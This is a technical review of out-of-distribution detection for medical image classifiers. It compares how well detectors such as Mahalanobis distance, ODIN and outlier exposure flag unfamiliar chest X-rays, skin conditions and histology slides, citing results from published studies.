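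$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big].$$

This fixes the weakness in the ordinary training loss, which does not constrain the overall level of the energy. The limits depend on the classifier, so *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, sets them from the energies that its classifier already gives to ID and OOD validation images rather than copying the original values.

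Outlier exposure relies on the training outliers resembling the images that will arrive later. Liang and colleagues object that the possible OOD images are endless, and Wang and colleagues warn of a bias towards whichever outliers the researchers chose. A chest X-ray classifier trained with images of knees and hands as outliers may reject an elbow, yet remain confident about an unfamiliar lung disease. Synthetic-anomaly training avoids collecting outliers by inserting artificial defects into normal images, but it also depends on how well those defects represent real ones.

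## Which detectors work best on chest X-rays?

Among detectors trained only on chest X-rays, the Mahalanobis distance has been the best at detecting X-rays of other body parts, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 in three studies. No detector has been reliable at detecting chest X-rays that show an unfamiliar disease. The Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance on these, and only ODIN has exceeded an AUROC of 0.8, in a single study.

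### Three kinds of unsuitable image

Cao and colleagues found much the same divide in 2020. They ran four evaluations, each with its own classifier, and sorted the OOD images into unrelated images, badly prepared ones and unseen conditions.

| ID images and task | Unrelated images | Badly prepared images | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays: 10 findings | Common set; limb X-rays | Side views, front-to-back views, children | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung |
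| Side-view chest X-rays: 10 findings | Common set; limb X-rays | Frontal views, children | The same four findings |
| Fundus images: diabetic retinopathy | Common set | Fundus images of bad quality, outliers | Images from a glaucoma collection |
| Lymph node slides: cancer | Common set; blood smears | Bowel and kidney tissue in other dyes; breast cancer tissue | None |

The common set contained handwritten digits, letters, small photographs, pictures of clothing and random noise.

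The simplest detector compared the pixels of each image with those of 1,000 training images. A larger group used the classifier: MSP, a support vector machine on the logits, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours in feature space, and a "binary classifier", a logistic regression trained to separate the features of ID and OOD images. A third group used autoencoders. Every detector received some OOD images, at least to set its threshold. The test sets held equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

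Cao and colleagues found that many detectors adequately detected unrelated and badly prepared images in the chest and fundus evaluations, but they do not conclude the same for histology. Every detector had difficulty with unseen conditions. On both frontal and side-view chest X-rays, none detected these conditions significantly more accurately than chance across the repeated trials.

The frontal evaluation could exaggerate this contrast because it draws on two collections. Its ID images and its images of unseen conditions come from the same American collection, while its badly prepared images come from PadChest, a Spanish one. A detector could succeed on the badly prepared images just by picking up differences between the hospitals. But the contrast also appears in the side-view evaluation, where all the chest X-rays come from PadChest.

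The binary classifier had the best accuracy and average precision across all evaluations, and Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default. Except on fundus images, the three best classifier-based detectors were more accurate than every autoencoder. The autoencoders were handicapped by working on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves little of a small nodule visible.

The binary classifier is a form of outlier exposure. Cao and colleagues suspect that it did well on unrelated images because they trained it on three different OOD datasets at a time. It did not have that variety for unseen conditions, where it was trained on one of the four withheld chest findings and could not recognise the other three.

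The Mahalanobis distance took much longer to set up and run than the other classifier-based methods. A nearest-neighbour detector offered the best balance of speed and accuracy, but it has to store training images, which may be unacceptable where patient data are private.

### X-rays of other body parts

Çallı and colleagues' detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance at the best of five layers, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on X-rays of the wrong anatomy or orientation. MSP scored 0.80 on the same images. At a threshold that caught 99% of the OOD images, the Mahalanobis detector missed about a tenth of the side-view chest X-rays and no other OOD images. Many of its false alarms were chest X-rays with poor framing, artefacts or foreign objects, which a hospital might want checked anyway. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the ordinary X-rays came from a public collection and the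 OOD ones from their own institute.

Wollek and colleagues used three public collections as OOD test sets for CheXnet. IRMA covers many body parts, and they removed its chest X-rays. MURA contains X-rays of arm and hand bones, and Bone Age contains X-rays of children's hands. Without a detector, CheXnet accepts every image, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 0.5.

In-distribution voting, the paper's own method, adds some OOD images to the classifier's training data, with all 15 target outputs set to zero. It then flags an image as OOD only if every output falls below its own threshold. A healthy chest X-ray passes because its "no finding" output is high.

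| Detector | OOD images in training | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised training | None | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.439 |
| Largest logit | None | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Energy, label by label | None | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Voting | 3,088 photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Voting | 3,088 IRMA X-rays | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
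| Voting | 1,544 of each | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In the main comparison, voting trained on photographs and IRMA X-rays averaged 0.999, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.982. The comparison favors voting, which was trained with examples of outliers, while the Mahalanobis detector was trained only on chest X-rays. The IRMA test images come from the same collection as half of those outliers, so they don't test how well voting detects unfamiliar kinds of image. This version of voting wasn't trained on MURA or Bone Age, but IRMA covers so many body parts that the training outliers probably included similar hands and arms.

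With 3,088 ImageNet photographs as training outliers, voting averaged 0.913, well below the Mahalanobis distance. With about 218,000 photographs it reached 0.97 to 1.00, but the classifier's mean AUROC for chest findings fell from 0.830 to 0.802. The small mixed set did not cause this drop. A narrow set of outliers helped least. After training on 8,179 X-rays of children's hands, voting scored 1.00 on other children's hands and 0.71 on IRMA. A hospital that can collect its own misdirected X-rays has good reason to train on them. On this evidence, the Mahalanobis distance is the safer choice for body parts missing from that collection.

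Wollek and colleagues attribute the weak results of the logit-based detectors to "label overfitting", meaning that the classifier's outputs make sense only if the image is a chest X-ray. These detectors did better in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer classifier on 400 chest X-rays and 400 bone X-rays. The top probability scored 0.964, energy 0.966 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.991. The order is the same as before, but the scores are much closer together. The bone X-rays all came from one collection of fractures, so they were less varied than the IRMA images.

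Almughamisi and colleagues also tested a combined rule that flags an image if any one of the detectors does. It caught all 400 bone X-rays and wrongly flagged 14 of the 400 chest X-rays. A combination can help when one detector misses an image. For example, the classifier labeled one foot X-ray "no finding", and an entropy score, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, failed to flag it, but the other three scores all crossed their thresholds.

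One outlier in the literature is the AUROC of 0.81 that Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) quote for a Mahalanobis detector on IRMA in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*. Wollek and colleagues measured 0.973. Karimi, Farnia and Bae do not describe the classifier or layer the detector used, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Wrong views and children's chests

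Karimi and colleagues built a detector specifically for side views, the hardest images for the detector by Çallı and colleagues. They trained a generative adversarial network on frontal X-rays. Its generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. To test a new X-ray, the detector searches for the list of numbers whose generated image is closest to it. It then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and flags the X-ray if the p-value is below 0.05.

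The detector caught 95% of side views without a false alarm, for an accuracy of 97.5%. Both views came from the same American collection, MIMIC-CXR, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. But accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 97.5%, depending on how closely the generated image had to match before the test began. When the researchers reversed the roles and trained the detector on side views, its best accuracy was 92.5%. They tested it against only an edge detector, which reached 83%, and a comparison of brightness histograms, which reached 73.5%, so we don't know whether it improves on the Mahalanobis distance.

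In a broader comparison in *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (June 2026) used adult chest X-rays as ID images and children's as OOD images. They ran all the detectors on features from a general-purpose vision transformer instead of training a network on X-rays, and added a small linear classifier for the detectors that needed logits.

| Detector | AUROC, adults against children |
|---|---|
| ViM | 0.593 |
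| MSP | 0.716 |
| ODIN | 0.716 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.918 |
| Autoencoder on features | 0.927 |
| Residual score | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.931 |
| MaRS | 0.940 |

Mahalanobis++ normalises the features before it computes the distance. MaRS, the researchers' own method, trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the feature vector instead of the image, then takes the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error. Errors count for more in directions where the autoencoder usually makes almost none on ID images. This explains MaRS's gain over the plain autoencoder, which weights errors in all directions equally.

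MaRS beats Mahalanobis++ by only 0.009. The more important gap is between the detectors that use only features, which all score above 0.9, and those that use logits. The logits probably lower ViM's score, since the residual score does well without them. All these scores may overstate how well the detectors work, because the adult and child X-rays come from different collections and a detector can exploit any difference in how the two were processed.

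### Diseases missing from the training set

Berger and colleagues removed that shortcut by taking ID and OOD images from the same collection, CheXpert. They first checked their versions of the detectors on a standard test that uses photographs of ten kinds of object as ID images and pictures of house numbers as OOD images. Then they trained two chest X-ray classifiers. One distinguished an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and its OOD images showed fractures. The other distinguished lung opacity from pleural effusion, and its OOD images showed fractures or pneumonia. They excluded X-rays with both ID and OOD labels.

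| Detector (AUROC) | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ensemble | 0.987 | 0.596 | 0.537 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 0.951 | 0.678 | 0.444 |
| ODIN, nudge only | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.865 |

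The Mahalanobis distance ranked first at detecting images of house numbers but last at detecting fractures. Deep ensembles, often considered reliable, scored below chance on fractures, the harder test. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.696 on house numbers and 0.519 on fractures, modestly better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) on both.

In the harder test, the classifier was generally more confident about the unfamiliar diseases than about the ones it was trained on. A likely reason is that it told lung opacity from pleural effusion correctly only 76% of the time. Its confidence must therefore have been low for many ID images, which raised their MSP scores.

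Berger and colleagues tested whether the Mahalanobis distance failed because of the number of dimensions. The layer they used had 401,408 values in the chest X-ray network, about ten times as many as in the network for photographs. Pooling the layer down lowered the AUROC from 0.60 to between 0.55 and 0.56. Their maps of the features suggested that the cause was poor separation instead. The classes of photographs formed clearly separate clusters, and the house numbers lay apart from them, but the two chest classes were less distinct and overlapped with the fractures. Hong and colleagues accept this explanation, and report that across the literature Mahalanobis detectors tend to do well when the whole context of the image changes and badly when only the disease changes.

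ODIN's success came entirely from its small changes to the pixels. Temperature scaling alone left the AUROC on fractures at 0.678, the same as MSP, as it should with only two classes. After the pixel changes, the clusters in a plot of the features were more compact, although some fracture images still lay among those of collapsed lungs.

Berger and colleagues' result for ODIN is the best for any detector on unseen chest diseases, but other studies found weaker results. ODIN did no better than chance on unseen chest findings when Cao and colleagues tested it with a classifier of ten findings instead of two. It tied with MSP in Di Salvo and colleagues' comparison of adults and children. Karimi and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.47 for it on COVID-19 images, again without describing the set-up. ODIN's performance seems to depend heavily on the classifier and the task, so Berger and colleagues'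 two tests are not enough to recommend it.

### Why a knee is easy and a new disease is hard

A Mahalanobis detector adds up deviations over all the features that a chest classifier computes. A knee X-ray has no ribs, lungs or heart, so nearly all of these features differ from those of a chest X-ray. A fractured rib changes only a small part of the image, and the normal differences between patients can hide its effect.

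A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. CheXnet has $d = 1{,}024$ features in its last layer. Suppose that they are independent, that each follows a Gaussian with variance 1 on ID images, and that an OOD image shifts some of them by a fixed amount. Let $\lambda$ be the sum of the squared shifts. The squared Mahalanobis distance then averages $d$ on ID images and $d+\lambda$ on OOD images, with variances of $2d$ and $2d+4\lambda$. With so many features both distances are close to Gaussian, so

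$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{4d+4\lambda}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If a knee X-ray shifts every feature by one standard deviation, $\lambda$ is 1,024 and the AUROC is 1 to many decimal places. If a fracture shifts ten features by the same amount, $\lambda$ is 10 and the AUROC is 0.56. These assumptions favor the detector, since a fracture may not change the trained network's features at all.

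A score that measured only along the direction of the shift would detect the fracture easily, separating the two groups by $\sqrt{10}$ standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.99. But the direction for a new disease is not known in advance, and knowing the direction for one disease helps little in predicting it for another. This would explain why the binary classifier of Cao and colleagues could learn from one withheld finding and still miss the other three.

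Using several layers of the network may help, but Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) found in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that the best layer depends on the type of unfamiliar pattern. Their tests included pacemakers and patients of a sex absent from the training data.

### Detectors that use text

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can also guide a detector by comparing a new X-ray with written descriptions. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested such models with normal chests and pneumonia as the ID classes and COVID-19 pneumonia as the unseen disease. This is a severe test because COVID-19 pneumonia fits the ID description of pneumonia quite well.

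For the radiology model, the MSP-like score based on class names reached an AUROC of 0.537. Longer descriptions, with details such as lesion shape and diagnostic criteria, raised this to 0.711. Adding a little training on labelled ID images raised it to 0.779, the best result in the comparison.

Surprisingly, the improved versions did worse on everyday photographs. The simple version scored 0.629, and the one with longer descriptions scored 0.351. The version that did best on COVID-19 scored 0.442, and it tended to rank a photograph as more familiar than a chest X-ray. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put nearly all photographs into one class with high confidence. Knee-type errors are therefore not easy for every kind of detector to catch, and a hospital that used this one would need a separate check for unrelated images.

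Text can also be used to name an unfamiliar finding, not just flag it. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) describes a challenge entry for six findings, including scoliosis and goitre, that had no labelled training examples. The entry compares each X-ray with a text prompt for each finding and returns six probabilities. Someone must name the findings in advance, and the underlying model had already learned from chest X-rays and their radiology reports, which may well mention scoliosis. The method addresses a shortage of labels, but it would still miss a disease that nobody has described.

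### X-rays from other hospitals

A detector may also need to warn that a classifier will perform badly on ordinary chest X-rays from other hospitals. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that feature-based detectors are poorly suited to this. Training encourages a network to ignore differences in how hospitals acquire images, so its features may not capture the differences that cause errors.

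The researchers instead group X-rays by features of the image itself. They use a Fourier transform to split each X-ray into coarse and fine patterns, record the average strength at each level of fineness, and group X-rays whose profiles have a similar shape. For three common findings, they trained classifiers on CheXpert and measured the AUROC of the diagnosis, not of OOD detection, within each group. The AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much.

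The classifiers often had a much lower diagnostic AUROC on X-rays with rare profiles, which belonged to groups of fewer than ten. This happened with collapsed lung tissue and pleural effusion in both MIMIC-CXR and the American collection that Cao and colleagues used. In PadChest, however, the classifiers diagnosed the same two findings better on rare profiles than on common ones. A hospital can therefore use unusual profiles to choose which X-rays to check, but not to determine whether the classifier has misread them.

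## Which detectors recognise unfamiliar skin conditions?

Detectors recognise unfamiliar skin conditions only moderately well. In the most detailed comparison, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 after being trained on 68 other rare conditions. Detectors trained only on familiar conditions usually score between 0.65 and 0.8. The Mahalanobis distance, which detects knee X-rays very well, scored 0.54 in one comparison and 0.68 in another.

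Most of these studies test near-OOD images, because dermatology has a very long list of rare diseases. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used a collection of cases that clinics had photographed for remote diagnosis. The 26 most common conditions accounted for about 80% of cases, and hundreds of others made up the remaining 20%. Some of these had only a single case, which isn't enough for a classifier to learn the condition. Public collections are narrower. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out that these collections normally cover about eight kinds of lesion, while doctors have identified a few thousand skin diseases.

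### Withholding a diagnosis

Researchers usually simulate unfamiliar conditions by removing one or more diagnoses from the training set and using their images as the OOD test set. The familiar and unfamiliar images then come from the same collection, as in the chest X-ray tests by Berger and colleagues.

Researchers who train or tune a detector on OOD images, as well as test it on them, need different skin conditions for each stage. Guha Roy and colleagues divided 199 rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. They note that this split may underestimate performance in a clinic, where some of the rare conditions used in training would appear again.

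### The unknown class in ISIC 2019

For its 2019 public challenge, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019) supplied 25,331 training images of eight diagnoses, all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that reduces glare from the skin. The test set added a ninth class, "none of the others", that was absent from the training images. This class made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026).

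Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the 25 best algorithms entered recognised 11% of the unknown images on average, about what a random choice among nine classes would achieve. The algorithms also put 8% of squamous cell carcinomas and 7% of dermatofibromas (harmless nodules) in the unknown class, so an "unknown" label was weak evidence that a condition was unfamiliar. The winning algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the unknown images, although its team had collected extra training images of healthy skin, warts and cysts.

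The scoring rule gave entrants little reason to do better on the unknown class. ISIC ranked them by balanced accuracy, the average recall across the nine classes, so the unknown class counted for one ninth of the score even though it made up a quarter of the images. The winner's balanced accuracy of 63.6% implies an average recall of about 71% on the eight familiar classes.

The unknown images showed mainly scars and harmless inflammation, but the 25 best algorithms labelled 47% of them as cancers. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are pink, and 31% of normal skin variations as melanoma. Acting on those labels would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. Dermatologists also found the unknown images hard, but they recognised 26% of them, while the algorithms in the same comparison recognised 6%.

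These figures measure final decisions, which depend on the threshold each team set, so an algorithm could rank the unknown images fairly well and still label almost none of them correctly.

### Gram matrices and their rivals

In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) measured how well detectors rank images of the unknown class against known ones, and also assembled six other OOD sets. They trained four standard networks on the ISIC 2019 images and compared the Mahalanobis distance with two Gram-matrix detectors, which flag unusual combinations of patterns. Their own version rescales the Gram values so that deviations are comparable across layers.

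The table gives the share of OOD images that each detector caught when it accepted 95% of ID images, averaged over the four networks.

| OOD images | Mahalanobis distance | Gram | Rescaled Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion-free skin, cropped from dermoscopy images | 37% | 75% | 75% |
| Healthy skin, from social networks | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| Skin lesions with a bounding box | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| Skin lesions with a box over 70% of the lesion | 98% | 100% | 100% |
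| Everyday photographs | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| Bowel tissue slides | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The detectors perform fairly similarly on unrelated images. The Gram detectors' clearest advantage is on lesion-free skin, where they detect twice as many images as the Mahalanobis distance. The ISIC unknown class, unlike the six other sets, shows unfamiliar diseases. On this class, the average AUROC was 0.54 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.68 for the original Gram detector and 0.70 for the rescaled one. Average precision was 0.21, 0.31 and 0.32, respectively. If Pacheco and colleagues used the whole test set, guessing would give an average precision of 0.25, so even the best detector was only modestly better than chance.

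Part of that improvement may come from detecting which hospital an image came from. All the unknown images came from Barcelona, while many of the familiar ones came from a Viennese collection. In *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021), Torop, Ghimire and colleagues found that a detector fitted to the Viennese images could pick out the Barcelona ones with an AUROC of about 0.95, even when every image showed an ordinary mole. A detector that rated all Barcelona images as slightly more unusual would therefore score above chance on the unknown class without recognising any disease.

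The Mahalanobis results on the six sets also depend heavily on tuning. Pacheco and colleagues call theirs "unbiased", which probably means that they did not fit the layer weights to the OOD set under test. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same detector on the same networks and images, but there it caught 73% of the lesion-free skin, compared with 37% in Pacheco and colleagues' results. The paper's own detector caught 85%, but it uses whichever layer works best on each OOD set, and a clinic could not determine that for images it has yet to receive.

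Zaid, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Out of distribution detection for skin and malaria images*, train their network without real OOD images. They make substitutes by pasting healthy skin from the same image over each lesion, then train the network to distinguish these from real lesions. They report catching 5 percentage points more OOD skin images than the previous best method. But the substitutes look much like the lesion-free skin in the test, so the gain may not carry over to a new disease.

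### Training on other rare conditions

Guha Roy and colleagues had a large supply of labelled rare conditions, which the dermoscopy researchers lacked. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. Each of the 26 ID conditions had at least 100 cases. The test set contained 1,192 ID cases and 937 OOD cases.

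One way to use rare conditions in training is to add a single "reject" class for all of them. But that class would contain 68 conditions with little in common. Guha Roy and colleagues gave each condition its own output instead, even those with one or two cases, and trained the classifier with a hierarchical outlier loss:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \lambda \log \sum_{c \in G(y)} p_c(x), \qquad s(x) = \sum_{c \in \text{rare}} p_c(x).$$

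Here $G(y)$ is the group that contains the correct condition $y$, either the 26 ID conditions or the 68 rare ones. The first term rewards the exact diagnosis. The second rewards probability assigned to any condition in the correct group, so the classifier also learns what separates rare conditions in general from common ones. The OOD score is the total probability the classifier assigns to the rare group.

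If a patient has a condition that was in neither group, the classifier might give eczema a probability of 0.30, the other 25 common conditions a combined 0.02, and each of the 68 rare conditions 0.01. Eczema is by far the most likely single condition, but the OOD score is 0.68.

| Detector | Rare conditions in training | AUROC | Accuracy on ID cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 69.1% |
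| MSP | No | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | Yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One reject class | Yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 separate classes, $\lambda = 0$ | Yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss, $\lambda = 1$ | Yes | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Splitting the single reject class into several produced most of the gain. The group term added about 0.01, and at $\lambda = 1$ it overwhelmed the diagnosis. Ordinary outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on the rare cases, barely helped.

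The researchers say the Mahalanobis detector did poorly because some ID conditions had too few cases to fit a Gaussian to 512 features reliably.

### Pretraining and ensembles

Guha Roy and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the network before it learned any diagnoses. Two trained it on labelled everyday photographs, one using ImageNet and the other using JFT, a much larger collection. The other two, SimCLR and MICLe, started with ImageNet training and continued with unlabelled skin photographs. SimCLR trains the network to give two altered copies of one image similar features, and MICLe does the same for different photographs of one case.

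| Pretraining (AUROC) | One reject class | Hierarchical loss | Hierarchical loss, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.792 |
| JFT | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.816 |
| SimCLR | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| MICLe | 0.767 | 0.788 | 0.805 |

The hierarchical loss improved detection every time, but with every kind of pretraining except JFT it also lowered diagnostic accuracy, by 2 to 5 percentage points. A likely cause is that the researchers stopped training when AUROC peaked on the validation set, and accuracy peaked at a different time.

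Five networks with the same pretraining start out identical except in their last layers, so they tend to make similar mistakes. The researchers therefore pooled all 40 networks and built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the validation results. The final ensemble contained three JFT networks and two MICLe networks, all with the hierarchical loss, and reached an AUROC of 0.830 and an accuracy of 76.3%.

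The ensemble's AUROC was 0.83, but its FPR@95 was 61%. If OOD cases count as the positives, as the paper's description of AUROC suggests, a clinic that wanted to catch 95% of cases with unfamiliar conditions would also flag 61% of cases with familiar ones.

Training on more rare conditions improved detection. With the JFT network, 17 conditions raised the AUROC only from 0.721 to 0.731, while 34 raised it to 0.774, 51 to 0.787 and all 68 to 0.794. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau yet, but the gain from 51 to 68 conditions was smaller than the variation between training runs. The weak result with 17 conditions is consistent with Cao and colleagues' results on chest X-rays, where training on one withheld finding did not help to detect the others.

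### Putting a cost on each error

A false alarm and a wrong diagnosis do different amounts of harm, so Guha Roy and colleagues gave each outcome a cost.

| True condition | System gives a diagnosis | System withholds its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 0 |

The costs imply a rule for when to withhold an answer. If $q$ is the probability that the condition is unfamiliar, and $a$ is the probability that the diagnosis is right when the condition is familiar, withholding costs less on average when

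$$q + (1-q)(1-a) > 0.5(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > 1 - \frac{1}{a+0.5}.$$

At the ensemble's average accuracy of 76%, the limit is about 21%, so the system should withhold its answer even when the condition is probably familiar. This helps explain why the lowest total cost came at a threshold that caught 92% of unfamiliar cases. The ensemble had a lower total cost than a baseline of five ImageNet networks with a single reject class, whatever share of unfamiliar cases they had to catch.

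The best threshold would probably be less strict in practice. Unfamiliar conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only 22% of the whole collection, and the rarer they are, the less often withholding a diagnosis helps. The penalties for wrong diagnoses also don't depend on whether the patient has a harmless rash or a life-threatening disease. Guha Roy and colleagues call the penalty values approximations. They measured performance by risk separately, and the ensemble's AUROC was highest, at 0.892, for conditions that could cause permanent or fatal harm, though that group had only 64 test cases.

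### Detectors without labelled outliers

Li and colleagues combined a neural network with an isolation forest, which splits the features at random until each image is separated from the others. Unusual images tend to need fewer splits. The method is non-parametric, so unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it does not assume that the features of each diagnosis follow a Gaussian distribution.

Without diagnostic labels, Torop and colleagues trained a network with SimCLR and scored each image by how isolated its features were compared with those of its nearest neighbours. Their OOD images showed the two rarest ISIC diagnoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. The best AUROC was 0.675 on the full collection, 0.779 on the Viennese images and 0.642 on those from Barcelona, which often have hair over the lesion or a black border. *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image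 Classification* (Combalia, Hueto and colleagues, 2020) had reported 0.800 with labels in a very similar test on Viennese images, so the labels seem to have added little there.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021), Kim, Tadesse and colleagues withheld the same two diagnoses. Subset scanning compares each network unit's activity on test images with its activity on ID images, then searches for the group of units whose activity is jointly most unusual. The researchers also tested subset scanning on SD-198, a collection of photographs taken with ordinary cameras and phones.

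| Detector (AUROC) | Dermatofibromas | Vascular lesions | SD-198 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.809 | 0.732 | 0.744 |
| ODIN | 0.723 | 0.653 | 0.745 |
| Subset scanning, softmax layer | 0.808 | 0.708 | 0.682 |
| Subset scanning, all layers, altered pixels | 0.476 | 0.404 | 0.910 |

The version that best detected a different kind of photograph did worse than chance on both unfamiliar diseases. Kim and colleagues suggest that altering the pixels blurs the details that distinguish one disease from another. No detector in the table beat MSP, the simplest one, on these diseases.

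These studies differ too much in design for their AUROCs to rank the detectors. Within a single study, changing the withheld diagnosis shifted MSP's AUROC by 0.08, and changing the hospital shifted that of Torop and colleagues' detector by 0.14. The choice of familiar images also matters, since the same detector's AUROC on Viennese images rose from 0.779 to 0.895 when Torop and colleagues counted only moles as ID. Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions are also a poor substitute for the scars and rashes in the ISIC unknown class, and an even poorer one for the 65 test conditions of Guha Roy and colleagues.

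### Differences by skin tone

Kim and colleagues estimated skin tone from the colour of the healthy skin in each image. In 13 of 18 comparisons, detectors did better on OOD images of dark skin than on those of light skin. For vascular lesions, ODIN scored 0.894 on dark skin and 0.640 on light skin, although there were only nine images of dark skin.

A higher AUROC on images of dark skin does not necessarily mean that a detector works better for dark-skinned patients. The researchers divided the OOD images by skin tone but do not report doing the same for the ID images, which mostly show light skin. A detector that treats dark skin itself as unusual would then score well on OOD images of dark skin, but raise more false alarms for dark-skinned patients with familiar conditions.

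Guha Roy and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar cases within each skin type. Their ensemble's AUROC was 0.829 for the two lightest types, 0.843 for beige skin, 0.848 for brown skin and 0.943 for the two darkest types. The last figure is based on 28 familiar and 18 unfamiliar cases, which are too few to show that the ensemble works better on dark skin.

### Rare diagnoses in the training set

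A detector can also mistake a rare but familiar disease for an unfamiliar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) trained on ISIC images, of which 59% showed moles and about 1% each showed dermatofibromas and vascular lesions. Classifiers tend to give some classes lower probabilities than others, so using the same threshold for every class produces false alarms mostly among the under-represented diagnoses.

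Their solution gives each diagnosis its own yes-or-no output and threshold, and flags an image only if every output falls below its threshold. This resembles the voting method for chest X-rays, but needs no OOD images to train the network. When actinic keratosis (a scaly patch caused by sun damage) was the withheld diagnosis, balanced accuracy over all eight classes was 58.1%. The separate thresholds raised balanced accuracy slightly even when the test set had no unfamiliar images, but ordinary accuracy fell when it had only a few.

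Class imbalance is still a concern in recent work. *Energy Balance Based Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports better detection on skin lesions with an energy-based training loss that helps the model learn minority classes. *Adaptive class rebalancing* (2026) still uses the ISIC 2019 test set, which includes an unknown class. The 0.83 from 2021 is still the best result for a broad range of unseen conditions, but a dermoscopy study would need a similar supply of rare diseases for a direct comparison.

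## Which detectors work best on histology slides?

On small images of tissue, ViM has the best overall record among standard detectors at recognising tissue types that a classifier never saw in training. In the broadest comparison, its AUROC reached 0.87 on breast tumours and 0.93 on colon tissue. The top softmax probability (MSP) was better at finding images of familiar tissue types that the classifier got wrong. On whole slides, the best results come from a 2026 detector that compares each slide with written descriptions and one example slide per diagnosis. It scored 0.94 to 0.99 on cancers of other organs and 0.87 on rare cancers of the same organ.

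### From thousands of patches to one score

A histology slide holds a thin slice of tissue, usually coloured with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). A scan can exceed a billion pixels, so software cuts it into patches. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* uses patches of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 3,800 patches per billion pixels.

Ordinary slides vary widely. A single bowel slide may contain tumour, healthy lining, connective tissue and fat. Laboratories also differ in their staining and scanners, and preparation can leave folds, air bubbles or pen marks. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, even the best models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss.

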